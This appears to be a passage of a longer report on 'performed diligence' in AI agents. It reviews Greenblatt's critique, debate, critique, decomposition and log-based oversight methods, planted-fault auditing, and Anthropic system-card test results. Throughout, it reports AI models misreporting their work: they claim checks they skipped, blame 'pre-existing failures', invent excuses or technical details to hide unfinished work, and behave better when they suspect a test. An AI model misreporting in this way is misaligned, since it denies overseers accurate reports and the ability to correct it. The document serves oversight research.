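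He also does not consider the fault minor. He worries that developers, or humanity as a whole, could mishandle a period of very fast AI progress because their models are bad at tasks that are hard to evaluate, such as alignment research and advice on how to handle that period.

He also says that current AIs are not aligned enough to automate alignment research. An earlier draft of the post had defined "pretty misaligned" this way, and Sam preferred that definition. Greenblatt replied that he had cut it to publish sooner and perhaps should have kept it. By that definition, the two agree that current models are pretty misaligned.

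They differ more on what should worry people next. Sam thinks the field puts too much effort into scheming compared with scalable oversight, and too little into automating alignment research directly. He expects the more frightening faults to arrive later than people feared, if at all, so very capable automated alignment researchers are more likely to come first. But performed diligence would then matter more, because those researchers would be of little use if nobody could rely on their reports of what they had checked.

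### Why developers have a reason to fix it

False claims of completion also hurt customers. One commenter on Greenblatt's post wrote that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke something in his code and then dismissed the newly failing test as a "pre-existing failure", almost always without checking whether the test had failed before. A customer who sees this every few days will complain or try a competitor's model.

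Another commenter runs a company that sells AI security scans. He said a large part of its work is preparing each task to give the model a strong impression that the company can check everything the model does. A developer whose model worked carefully without this preparation would have a better product to sell.

AI companies also use their own models. An agent that falsely claims to have validated a training method can waste a lot of computing power, and Greenblatt expects that companies will need to solve much of this problem before they can fully automate capabilities research.

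There are some signs that Anthropic has begun to correct the fault. A third commenter said that, at least a month before Greenblatt's post, a supplier of training environments had told him about new Anthropic rules meant to prevent some of these behaviours. He also found Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released a few days after the post, better at finishing whole tasks. This evidence is second-hand information and one user's impression, but if it is right, Anthropic was working on the fault before Greenblatt publicised it.

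The forum's curator objected that companies mostly fix problems customers can point to, while this fault is concentrated in work customers can't check. But he thought companies would still be under some pressure to fix it. If he switched to a model without the fault, the apps he built with it might be more pleasant to use, and he would probably notice even if he couldn't explain the difference.

The illustrative numbers for the 40-file audit give an idea of how strong that pressure might be. If 10% of programs contain a fault, a thorough audit misses a fault in 1% of cases and a six-file audit does so in about 8.7%. More than 90% of the customers who receive a hollow report therefore have no missed fault to complain about. But a developer with thousands of customers could still notice that one model's audits precede failures nearly nine times as often as another's. Developers can use this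 signal for ordinary software, as long as the failures come to light and somebody reports them, but they may never get it for a program that tests the safety of new models.

Greenblatt concludes that commercial incentives might help a lot but won't solve the problem. They don't push strongly towards AI that can work alone on very confusing conceptual questions, which he thinks people will eventually need. He also finds it plausible that companies will mishandle even the parts of the problem that cost them money. He advises safety researchers to leave the software engineering version of the problem to the companies and work on the cases that are hardest to check. He would also like outsiders to press companies to move some effort from raw capability to reducing sloppiness.

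A commenter who broadly agrees with Sam was more concerned about the timing. He sees real progress on this kind of misalignment, but thinks it is slower than the growth in high-stakes uses of AI, including alignment research.

### Greenblatt's forecasts

Greenblatt, the best-known critic of this behaviour, thinks developers will probably largely fix the specific version he described. In April 2026 he gave about a 70% chance that it would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated.

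The forecast requires the tasks to be as hard for the new model as Greenblatt's were for Opus 4.6, so honesty about last year's work isn't enough. But the 70% also covers the case where the behaviour merely stops being one of the few main obstacles to usefulness, which could happen because another obstacle got worse.

He is more confident that models will stop quitting early for no good reason than that they will stop overselling. Overselling matters more for performed diligence. An auditor that stops after six files and says so has done a poor job, but anyone reading its report knows how little to conclude from it.

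Greenblatt makes an exception for work that is very hard to check, where he thinks similar misalignment is very likely to persist. On such tasks, experts often disagree, no program can verify the result, and checking may not be much easier than doing the work. An overall safety assessment is clearly a task of this kind. He is less confident about other tasks, but expects the same misalignment where a quick review by an expert with AI help isn't enough, and a subtler form of it on easier tasks.

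### Four ways to fix it

Greenblatt distinguishes four routes to a commercial fix, which would help safety research to different degrees.

| What companies do | Effect on safety research that Greenblatt expects |
|---|---|
| Collect good data and labels for capabilities tasks that are fairly easy to verify | Perhaps little improvement on hard-to-check work, especially outside experiments that resemble capabilities research |
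| Steer capabilities research towards simple metrics and make models extremely good at improving them | No help with harder-to-check work |
| Develop methods like scalable oversight for tasks on which people largely agree | Help with parts of safety research, but nowhere near enough to hand it over to AIs |
| Rely on general techniques that carry good behaviour over from easy tasks to hard ones | Probably a full or nearly full solution if models aren't scheming, but by default little protection if they are |

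Sam's evidence matters most for the last row. If current models don't scheme, general techniques have a chance to work before models start scheming, which would defeat those techniques.

In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt assumes that companies already train models on small research tasks that a program can score, and that they can do much more of it. This suggests he expects them to take the first route in the table.

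He was more hopeful there about how far skills carry over. He expects models to become superhuman where feedback is quick and to be pretty good at the rest of research, and he said that current models can already match mediocre human researchers in machine learning. But a model's skill at running experiments can carry over without any care in reporting them. In his answer to Sam, Greenblatt said he had once expected a little training against everyday misbehaviour to generalise quite well. He no longer knows whether the problem looks easier or harder than he had thought.

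### The argument from confession

A more immediate reason for optimism on Sam's list is that models generally admit their mistakes when asked directly. Greenblatt found the same. If a model will truthfully say that it read only six files, the developer can apparently expose a hollow report with one question.

But the developer has to ask the right question. Greenblatt had models write a set of questions that each required several steps of reasoning. The first version gave away the answer to an intermediate step. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately identified the flaw.

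In another case he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. When he asked how the code worked, the model didn't mention that the new functions were unused, but it admitted this when he asked whether it had actually made the conversion.

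In both cases Greenblatt was close enough to the work to ask a useful question, but someone who receives 50 reports that mention no problems has no particular reason to suspect any of them. Asking every agent the same question at the end of every task may not be enough. Greenblatt tried something similar with a system that wouldn't let the model stop until it had output a set sentence affirming that it had thoroughly completed the task and the whole checklist. The model sometimes output the sentence when it was false.

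The model was also more candid with human users than with reviewer models. It responded readily to even a hint from a human that something was missing, but it often made excuses, such as a time limit that didn't exist, when a reviewer model pointed out the same kind of gap. This is a serious weakness in a company with tens of thousands of agents, because people can question only a few of them.

Frequent questions can also cause false alarms. Greenblatt found that when he asked a model to look for issues, it sometimes took the request as a hint that there was one. Once, it repeatedly asked him where the issue was, though there was none.

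Developers may be able to train models to disclose the truth unprompted. *Sam Marks's Shortform* discusses several recent papers on training models to report their own deceptive behaviour, including one from OpenAI on "confessions" and one from Marks's own group at Anthropic. Marks considers better honesty a crucial goal. If the method works well enough, every audit could come with an honest account of what the auditor skipped, and nobody would have to think to ask for it. The training still needs cases in which someone knows the truth, and these are hard to find for claims about how work was done that no log can confirm.

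Some evidence also counts against the premise that models confess. A commenter pointed to an example involving Mythos Preview in the system card for Opus 4.7. The model had never started a subtask. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model made a second false claim about its process, inventing technical details and saying that checking on the work would delay it.

Sam acknowledged that early versions of Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, taken steps to conceal mistakes, and he called one example "a terrifying thing to read in a system card". He believes that the final version no longer does this, and thought it very unlikely in this instance that the model had only learned to hide its mistakes better. The commenter wasn't persuaded that the behaviour had stopped. The card says only that its examples came from various versions of the model, which doesn't settle whether the final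 version still does it. Sam wants to see whether later models do the same before he changes his view much.

### Whether the model won't do the work or can't

A model can confess only what it knows. Wei Dai, another commenter on Greenblatt's post, separates two problems with handing alignment research to AI. The model may not try very hard because it has other motives, such as appearing to succeed, or it may try hard and make innocent mistakes because it isn't good enough at the work.

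Dai suggests that a lack of ability may be a more serious problem than a lack of effort, because it is harder to see. People notice a lack of effort even in fairly easy tasks, so they may well fix it. That could leave them with models that seem aligned but can't reliably solve hard alignment problems, even though their solutions look good to humans and to the models themselves.

If an agent skipped 34 files to finish early, the developer can change what training rewards, question the agent or read the log. None of these helps if the agent read every file carefully but didn't understand what it read. Its claim to have checked them will be sincere and consistent with the log. The developer then needs a more capable auditor, or at least needs to measure how often this agent misses faults.

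It isn't always possible to tell whether a model is misrepresenting its work or can't assess it. A reader on Redwood Research's blog asked Greenblatt how he distinguishes the two, and added that current models largely lack the ability to recognise their own limits. If a model quickly admits the problem, that is some evidence of misrepresentation, but Greenblatt doesn't know whether the information was readily available to the model when it wrote the report. He places the sloppiness of today's models somewhere between incompetence and effort directed at the wrong thing.

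A commenter asked Greenblatt why the sloppiness that spoils safety research wouldn't also spoil any complicated plan by AIs to seize power. Greenblatt answered that he had much more capable AIs in mind. They could do excellent work on a project such as building and running a robot army, where people can check whether the result appears to function, and still do poor conceptual research on safety, which is much harder to check. The commenter replied that equipping an army also involves many tasks that are hard to verify, and that AIs that prioritize apparent success would probably fail at them. This argument implies that the AIs will remain too unreliable to be very dangerous unless developers correct the fault.

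## The case that checks can be designed so that hollow work is caught

Oversight doesn't have to depend on the auditor's honesty. A shop owner who counts the till every evening will learn that money is missing, whether or not she trusts the cashier. Some researchers hope to design similar procedures for AI work, so that a model that skipped the checking would probably fail, whatever habits it learned in training.

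The best-known procedures are scalable oversight methods. Researchers designed them mainly to expose wrong answers, but skipped work doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. As a test case, suppose that file 23 of the 40-file program contains a reversed comparison, so models that score below the safety threshold pass. The auditor opened six files, but not file 23, and reported that it had reviewed all 40 and found no problems.

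### Critique

In critique, the developer gives the auditor's report to a second model and asks it to find problems with the report. The developer then checks the objections and decides whether to accept the audit.

How much a critic can catch depends on what it can see. A critic that sees only the report might call it vague, but it can't tell a full audit from a partial one. If it can also open the program, it may find the reversed comparison in file 23 and quote the line, which the developer can confirm in a minute. If it also has the log, it can list the 34 unopened files without reading any of them.

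The log matters most when the program is sound. If the skipped files contain no faults, the finding is true, and a critic that attacks it will fail. The false claim to have reviewed 40 files then goes uncaught, and the developer keeps trusting an auditor that may well miss the next fault. A critic without the log also has to do much of the work that the auditor skipped, and it may skip the same files.

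*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious that critics will keep up as models improve.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, who later co-wrote the Bowkis paper, proposed debate with colleagues in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Training rewards whichever of the two models convinces the judge. Applied to the audit, a debate might go like this:

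1. The auditor claims that the program has no faults.
2. The opponent replies that there is a fault in file 23.
3. The auditor maintains that file 23 works correctly.
4. The opponent quotes line 88 and says that the comparison is reversed.
5. The judge reads line 88 and decides who is right.

The judge has read one line instead of 40 files. The method also changes what training rewards, because an opponent wins by finding a real fault and an auditor that claims too much is likely to lose. Neither pressure exists when a grader sees only the report.

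A skipped file is therefore exposed if it contains a fault and the opponent has read it. If both models skipped file 23, neither will mention it. They could instead debate the claim "I reviewed all 40 files", which the log would settle. Without a log, the opponent might challenge the auditor to explain what file 23 does, but the auditor could open the file during the debate and answer correctly. That would improve the audit, because the file would now have been read, but it wouldn't show whether the original report was true.

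#### What the theory promises

The 2018 paper shows that, in theory, a judge with limited computing time could use ideal debaters to settle any question in a class called PSPACE, roughly the questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The paper also warns that this theory leaves out many important considerations.

One difficulty with the original debate framework was its assumption that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, a number that can double each time the problem grows by one element. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can always succeed with a polynomial number of steps, which grows far more slowly, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. Without such a result, an opponent might know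 that an audit was hollow but lack the computation needed to prove it.

Another difficulty is the obfuscated argument, which is persuasive but hard for the judge to evaluate. An auditor might defend file 23 with a long account of how it interacts with a dozen other files, in which no single step looks wrong. Elasky and his co-authors mention newer theoretical work that aims to reduce this risk, but they didn't test it.

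#### What the experiments have found

When Irving and his colleagues proposed debate, they had tried only a basic experiment with MNIST images of handwritten digits. Later experiments usually compared debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions that model. A developer who receives a single audit report and can question only its author is in much the same position as that judge.

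*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews several of these experiments. Judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were people, they caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. But forcing a consultant to defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen may make consultancy look worse than it is.

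Debate helped judges most when they couldn't see the evidence, such as a passage that only the debaters had read. Its advantage shrank when judges could read the passage too, which suggests that debate had mainly helped them find evidence. That may still be useful for auditing, since a developer who reads reports but not code is in the same position as a judge who hasn't read the passage.

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge all the evidence and didn't make any model argue against its own judgment. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, so a program could check every verdict. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves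 everything scores badly.

Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models:

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points, not significant |
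| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, not significant |

In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones barely more often. For catching hollow reports, reducing wrong approvals is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, because hollow reports do harm when someone approves them.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections for itself. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did much less checking of their own once they had the critic's assessment. They tended to take its disagreement as evidence in itself. A developer who takes a critic's "I found no faults in file 23" on trust, just as they would the auditor's, has only added a second report that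 may be hollow.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and one independent critique gave most of the benefit at lower cost. This suggests that an audit should pay for a critic that reads the files before it pays for a long exchange. But there were only five pairings, the successful ones were also the most capable, and the authors don't claim that the result carries over to work that no program can verify.

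Human judges may do better than models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) adjusted for what judges believed before the debate, so that debate wasn't credited with answers they already knew. People gained from debate, while weaker models mostly didn't gain as much. Before that adjustment, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the fall could be chance (p = .068). The mixed results for model judges are a problem for a company that runs thousands of agents, because it can't have a person judge every debate.

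The debaters may not need to be opponents. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two models work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a judge can verify. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average and by up to 27.5% in some conditions. Like ordinary debate, the method is useful for the audit because the dispute has to end at something the judge can check, such as line 88.

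### Decomposition

A developer can also divide the work before anyone does it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones, and tested it in simple algorithmic settings.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes one version. In the basic step, written Amp(M), a person answers a question with access to a model M. Developers then train M to imitate their joint answers, and repeat the step with the improved model. To audit the program, the person might split "Does this program have a fault?" into 40 questions, one for each file, ask M each one and combine the answers. The question about a long file could be split again, with one question for each function.

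If M leaves out file 23, the gap is obvious because the person's list has no answer for that file. An auditor that writes its own report can hide the same gap in a general statement. But M can also answer "no fault" for file 23 without reading it, which makes the list complete but leaves one entry hollow. Checking that entry takes the person less work than checking a whole audit, but something has to prompt the check. If the entry goes unchecked, the next version of M learns to imitate a result that contains the hollow answer.

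The list can also omit questions. If files 8 and 23 each work correctly but use different units for the same score, the answers about all 40 files may be true even though the program is faulty. There are 780 pairs of files, and nobody is likely to ask about each one.

Recursive reward modelling uses the divided work to train the next auditor. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the underlying method, which learns from a user's feedback what counts as good work, then uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to produce it. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, explains the recursive part. People give feedback to the first agent on their own, then that agent helps them give feedback on a second agent's harder work, and so on.

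For the audit, one trained helper could run the program's tests, another could explain unfamiliar functions, and a third could compare the report with the log. A person would use their answers to grade the audit. If the third helper made the comparison properly, it would expose the skipped files. If it reported a match without checking, the person would probably give the hollow audit a good grade, and training would make the next auditor more likely to produce hollow work too. Since each generation depends on feedback from the one before, one helper that skips its check could affect several later models.

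### Two objections from the UK AI Security Institute

These methods will be harder to apply to an overall safety assessment than the 40-file audit suggests. In the audit, line 88 is either right or wrong, and one serious fault is enough to reject the program. Bowkis and colleagues argue that neither condition holds when people have to judge whether the next model is scheming.

Their first objection is that some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model reveals about the next agent. The main protocols assume that one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly. But experts may disagree about this one, and a wrong answer could invalidate every assessment that relies on the experiment.

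The authors still think decomposition is worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research. They also consider simpler improvements, such as choosing and training judges carefully, making agents point out their important decisions, or using the Delphi method, a structured way for experts to give and revise opinions. They expect these to be insufficient because human judgement is limited even with good procedures.

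Their second objection is about recombining the answers. Debate treats a claim as a deductive argument, which an opponent can defeat by showing that one step is false. But a safety assessment is made up of probabilities whose errors may be linked, as with the ten papers that share an assumption. Every paper might be correct within its stated uncertainty, so an opponent would have no false step to attack.

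An opponent could still point out that all ten papers rely on the same theory. That criticism would be useful, and a judge could confirm it by reading the papers. But the judge would then have to decide how far to lower the combined estimate, and existing protocols give no satisfactory way to make that decision. The paper suggests borrowing from forecasting and from safety engineering, where Bayesian belief networks map how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

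### The remedies they propose

One of the paper's proposals, called "compactification", would reduce the amount of evidence people have to combine. Agents would periodically produce a few completely new studies, chosen to capture the lessons of a large body of research. To score the new studies, a separate agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. Training could then improve the score.

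This might help a good deal with hollow reports. Nobody can examine the logs of 500 studies, but a research team could examine five closely and repeat their main experiments. There would also be fewer hidden links to account for. The scoring rule's weakness is that it treats the original conclusions as the standard. Suppose an early study falsely reported that it had validated a measure, and a new study tested the measure properly and found that it didn't work. This correct finding would make the new study worse at predicting the old conclusions and could lower its score. The developer would need to look into such disagreements before using the score in training.

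Most of the other proposals need test questions that are hard to judge but have known answers. The paper suggests two sources. The first is tasks that specialists find easy to judge and non-specialists find hard. Researchers can use these to measure whether debate or critique brings the non-specialist closer to the specialist's verdict. The second is finished projects whose results appeared after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The people running the test know how these projects turned out, but the model can't have memorised the results.

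Researchers could give an agent the notes, code and draft documents from the middle of a finished project and compare how it continues with what the human team did. They could also ask non-specialists to solve problems with known answers with the help of agents, and vary how the team reviews the work. If one form of review led to the correct result more often, a developer would have some reason to prefer it for questions nobody has answered yet. However, these tests may leave out the hardest questions, because they can only use questions somebody has already answered.

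The proposal most relevant to performed diligence is an exercise between two teams. One team prompts an agent to hide errors in research papers, and the other uses agents to help find them. The organisers record which errors the second team misses and which forms of review catch the rest. Deliberately hidden errors may differ from those a careless model makes, but the exercise would at least measure the share of errors that research review catches, which is much harder to measure than the share caught in code.

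Better oversight could also save effort in training. A developer could train agents on tasks that are easier to judge, then use a resource-intensive protocol only to check whether good performance carries over to harder ones. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it becomes good at designing new ones. According to the paper, this training is no better than the tests it uses, so someone still has to judge the new designs.

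### Checks on what the auditor did

The methods so far mostly examine answers, but a developer can also check process claims directly, most simply by comparing the report with the tool log. A program lists the process claims and looks for the events that each one requires. "I reviewed file 23" requires a command that opened the file, and "all 212 tests passed" requires a test command whose output shows 212 passes. The hollow audit fails this check because the agent never opened 34 files. If agents state their claims in a fixed form, the comparison takes almost no effort, so a developer can run it on every report.

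The log has to show how much text the model received as well as the command it issued, because a tool may cut off the output of a long file. Agents also mustn't be able to edit the record. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines in which OpenAI recommended keeping agents' transcripts in tamper-proof storage, such as accounts where data can be written only once. The stated purpose was to investigate incidents reliably, but the same record would also work for routine audits.

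Even a perfect log shows only that the model opened a file, not that it understood the contents. One command can print all 40 files in a second, and a model that paid attention to six of them would pass a check of the log. The model's written reasoning might reveal more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, which the company says it measures during training and before deployment. But a model is much harder to catch if its reasoning leaves out an intention to cheat.

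#### Evidence for each claim

The developer can require a file, line or command for every claim, rather than just a list of files. The auditor would then have to identify the lines in file 23 that compare a score with the threshold and explain why they are correct. An auditor that hasn't read the file will probably cite lines that don't exist or don't do what the report claims, and a simple search will expose the lines that don't exist. If it reads the file to find the right lines, it has done some of the audit.

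Requiring citations works less well for a clean report than for a reported fault. No single line proves that a file has no faults, and an auditor could cite a correct line near the top of the file while ignoring a fault on line 88. The citations also take time to check. Five for each of 40 files would give a reviewer 200 to check, and a reviewer in a hurry may be reassured by the number alone.

A safety case applies a similar rule to a whole system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, defines safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". It says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and should ideally meet the standard of a safety case. It calls safety cases an aspiration because new behaviour at each level of capability makes them hard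 to do as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

A safety case makes it easier to see which experiment supports which conclusion, but it doesn't show that anyone ran the experiment properly. If an agent reports that it removed only malformed transcripts, a link to that report leads only to the agent's claim about what it did, so a reviewer still has to check the transcripts themselves.

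#### Repeating a random sample

After the report arrives, the developer can choose some of its results at random, repeat the work and compare the outcomes. The auditor can't concentrate its effort on the sample because the choice is random and comes after the audit is finished.

The number of repeats needed depends on how much of the report is false. If an agent has invented 5% of a large number of results, and the invented ones are all wrong, ten repeats have a 40% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 repeats. Some experiments on models also give slightly different results each time, so the developer has to decide in advance how large a difference would be suspicious.

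Repeating work tests the finding but may not test the claim about how the work was done. If an auditor invented the statement that all 212 tests passed, and the tests do pass, rerunning them will not reveal the invention. For the same reason, repeating part of the 40-file audit is a rather weak check. If the only fault is in file 23 and the developer has someone audit three random files again, the chance that file 23 is among them is 7.5%. Checking the log for the same three files would expose the false claim unless the auditor happened to have opened all three, and the chance of that is only about 0.2%.

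### Planted faults

Planted faults test whether an auditor can find faults as well as whether it opened the files. The developer inserts the faults at random places in a copy of the program, submits the copy for a normal audit, and deletes the copy afterwards.

Even three planted faults are quite effective against the hollow audit. There are 9,880 ways to choose three files out of 40, and only 20 of them consist entirely of files from the six that the auditor opened. The auditor therefore has a 0.20% chance of finding all three faults, even if it recognises every fault in the files it reads. The chance is 0.34% if more than one fault can go into the same file.

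But the developer shouldn't demand a perfect score. An auditor that reads everything and catches 90% of faults would find all three only 73% of the time. If the developer accepts two out of three, this auditor passes 97% of the time and the six-file auditor passes about 5%.

Showing that an auditor is actually good takes many more faults. Let m be its miss rate, which is one minus its catch rate. If each planted fault is an independent test, the chance of finding all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of m at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

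m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A higher miss rate would have made a perfect score even less likely. The last column of the table shows the result of putting each bound into the earlier formula, using the same illustrative 10% chance that the program had a fault before the audit.

| Planted faults, all found | Upper bound on miss rate | Upper bound on risk after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 6.6% |
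| 10 | 26% | 2.8% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Three planted faults can expose an auditor that read only six files, but they reveal little about how often an auditor that read every file misses faults. An honest auditor that catches 90% of faults would find all 30 planted faults only about 4% of the time. If it found 27, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 24%.

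The developer could plant three faults in each of 100 programs due for ordinary audits, rather than 300 in one program. This would test every report for gross neglect and gradually build up an estimate of the miss rate. It also helps with the worry that a model might work harder in a trial than in a real audit, because every real audit would also be a trial. The new risk is that somebody might forget to remove a planted fault from a program the developer later uses.

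#### What the bound leaves out

The calculation applies only to faults like the planted ones. An auditor that finds 300 reversed comparisons may have a miss rate below 1% for reversed comparisons and still overlook every pair of files that use different units. People tend to plant faults they can think of and describe, but the faults that matter may be ones nobody thought of. Faults taken from past failures would be more realistic, but there may be few of them, and a model may have seen the public ones in training.

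The score also has to count false alarms, because an auditor that reported every line as suspicious would find every planted fault and still be useless. This is why Elasky and his co-authors used a measure that gives weight to both correct and incorrect solutions.

A model might notice a planted fault that looks out of place, for example because it doesn't match the style of the surrounding code. It might then realise that the audit is a test and work more carefully than usual. OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, The Indian Express reports. For planted faults, a developer could use logs to compare the model's effort on programs with and without them. If the model reads 40 files when there are planted faults and six when there aren't, the miss rate from the test is a poor guide to how the model performs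 in ordinary use.

Planting flaws is also much harder outside code. A developer could alter a number in a results table or leave out a control condition, and would know what a reviewer should find. But it is less clear how to plant a mistaken judgement about whether an experiment generalises, since experts might disagree about whether it was a mistake.

### When the check becomes part of training

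A developer who discovers that agents skip files could train them not to by rewarding reports that pass the check, but the agents may then learn only to pass it. Rewarding agreement with the log could produce an auditor that opens every file but pays attention to only a few. Rewarding citations could produce one that is good at finding quotable lines, and rewarding the discovery of planted faults could produce one that looks for whatever distinguishes them from natural faults. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

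Under OpenAI's guidelines, automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning during training. This is meant to keep the reasoning useful as evidence. If graders penalised suspicious reasoning, a model could learn to leave it out while behaving as before, and monitors that relied on the reasoning would then miss the behaviour.

A developer can likewise keep some other checks out of training. For example, it could train on several kinds of planted faults and reserve different kinds for measurement. If the auditor improves on both sets, it has probably learned something more general than how to recognise the training examples. If it improves only on the first, the developer can change the tasks and measure again. However, each repetition makes the reserved check slightly less informative, because a developer who keeps adjusting the training until the auditor passes is selecting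 for auditors that pass, though more slowly than by training on the check directly.

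## How often models report checking they did not do

To measure how often a model reports checks it did not do, someone has to know what the model did each time it claimed to have checked something. This is rarely possible in ordinary use, so most published figures come from small tests designed to catch false reports, where the developer already knows the truth. On several of those tests, newer models misreport their work far less often than models released a few months earlier. The rate has changed less in records of real work, and at least one recent model behaves better when it has reason to think someone is testing it.

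### Anthropic's tests of diligence

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, released in spring 2026 about six weeks after Opus 4.7, contains four tests of diligence. According to Anthropic, early models that left out something important had usually failed to notice it, but recent models increasingly notice it and still don't mention it, perhaps because they are absorbed in the task or because the information would be inconvenient. Anthropic therefore now treats a lack of diligence as an alignment problem.

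In one test, Claude analyses a small dataset with a few broken data points. It either writes the analysis program itself or gets an existing one that handles the broken points badly, for instance by counting a failed measurement as zero, which distorts the average. Claude should notice this and fix it before reporting a number. When models failed, they had usually noticed the problem and reported the number anyway, and Opus 4.5 was especially prone to this. Opus 4.8 was the first model that never reported a false number.

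Another test measures how honestly models summarize coding work. Anthropic gives the model the record of a partly failed coding job, as if the model had just done it, and asks for a summary. The code may still fail a test, lack a requested feature, or include a design decision the model made without approval. The request may be neutral or begin with praise, but it never asks whether anything went wrong. Opus 4.8 failed to mention the important problems 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this a five-fold reduction, although the percentages differ by a factor of about 7.5. It says the improvement over Opus 4.7 was almost as large.

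These percentages apply only to jobs that went wrong. If, for illustration, 100 of every 1,000 jobs contained a failure of this kind, a model like Mythos Preview would leave about 28 of those failures out of its summaries, and a model like Opus 4.8 would leave out about four. Someone reading all 1,000 summaries would still have no way of telling which four jobs had unreported failures.

For the test of lazy investigation, Anthropic writes small, deliberately misleading programs. A function might silently cap one of the values that other functions pass to it. Claude has to say what the value will be in a particular case, and must trace it through several files to answer correctly. Opus 4.8 made no mistakes. The next best model, Opus 4.7, answered wrongly 25% of the time.

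The last test measures overconfidence. A user asks for the exact command to run a tool that didn't appear in the model's training data. In one version, Claude can't look up the answer and should admit that it doesn't know. In the other, the user quotes a slightly wrong example from a teammate, and Claude can check it. Opus 4.8 had nearly perfect scores on both versions, more than ten times better than Opus 4.7. The second version is close to performed diligence, because a model that confirms the example without trying it gives the false impression that it checked.

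Anthropic also reports an even more direct test for invented checks, using 500 prompts that ask the model to run code, read a file or query a database when it has no tool for doing so. A model that makes up the output has reported a check that can't have happened. Opus 4.8 did best on this test too. On a companion set of 500 prompts that refer to missing material, such as an attachment that wasn't included, it did slightly worse than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, though the difference was within the margin of error.

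A perfect score on a short test doesn't show that a model never fails. A model that makes no mistakes on 30 problems could still have a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, by the formula used earlier for planted faults. But the drop from 25% to zero, together with the drop in misleading summaries, is hard to explain by chance on tests of any reasonable size.

Other results suggest that Opus 4.8 may have become more willing to admit what it doesn't know. On four tests of factual recall, it gave the fewest wrong answers of the six models, mainly because it declined to answer when it was unsure. It didn't know more than the others. An auditor with the same habit would be more likely to say that it had read only six of the 40 files. However, Opus 4.8 did somewhat worse than Mythos Preview on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own stated belief when a user or an instruction pushes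 it to. Its large improvement in honesty about code therefore doesn't guarantee improvement in other kinds of honesty.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, concluded that honesty had improved in every area, most of all when the model worked as an agent, but that the model had become somewhat worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it read. He thinks this is probably because Anthropic removed some of the training for such situations to avoid dishonesty. If he is right, Anthropic could trace part of the dishonesty to particular training and was willing to accept some loss of resistance to correct it, as people who consider performed diligence an ordinary fault would expect.

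### What happened in real sessions

The same system card includes examples from everyday use. Anthropic's researchers used the final version of Opus 4.8 in about 5,600 sessions and flagged cases where it fell short of a competent human colleague. Anthropic describes five of these cases, and two are clear examples of performed diligence.

#### The model that wasn't watching

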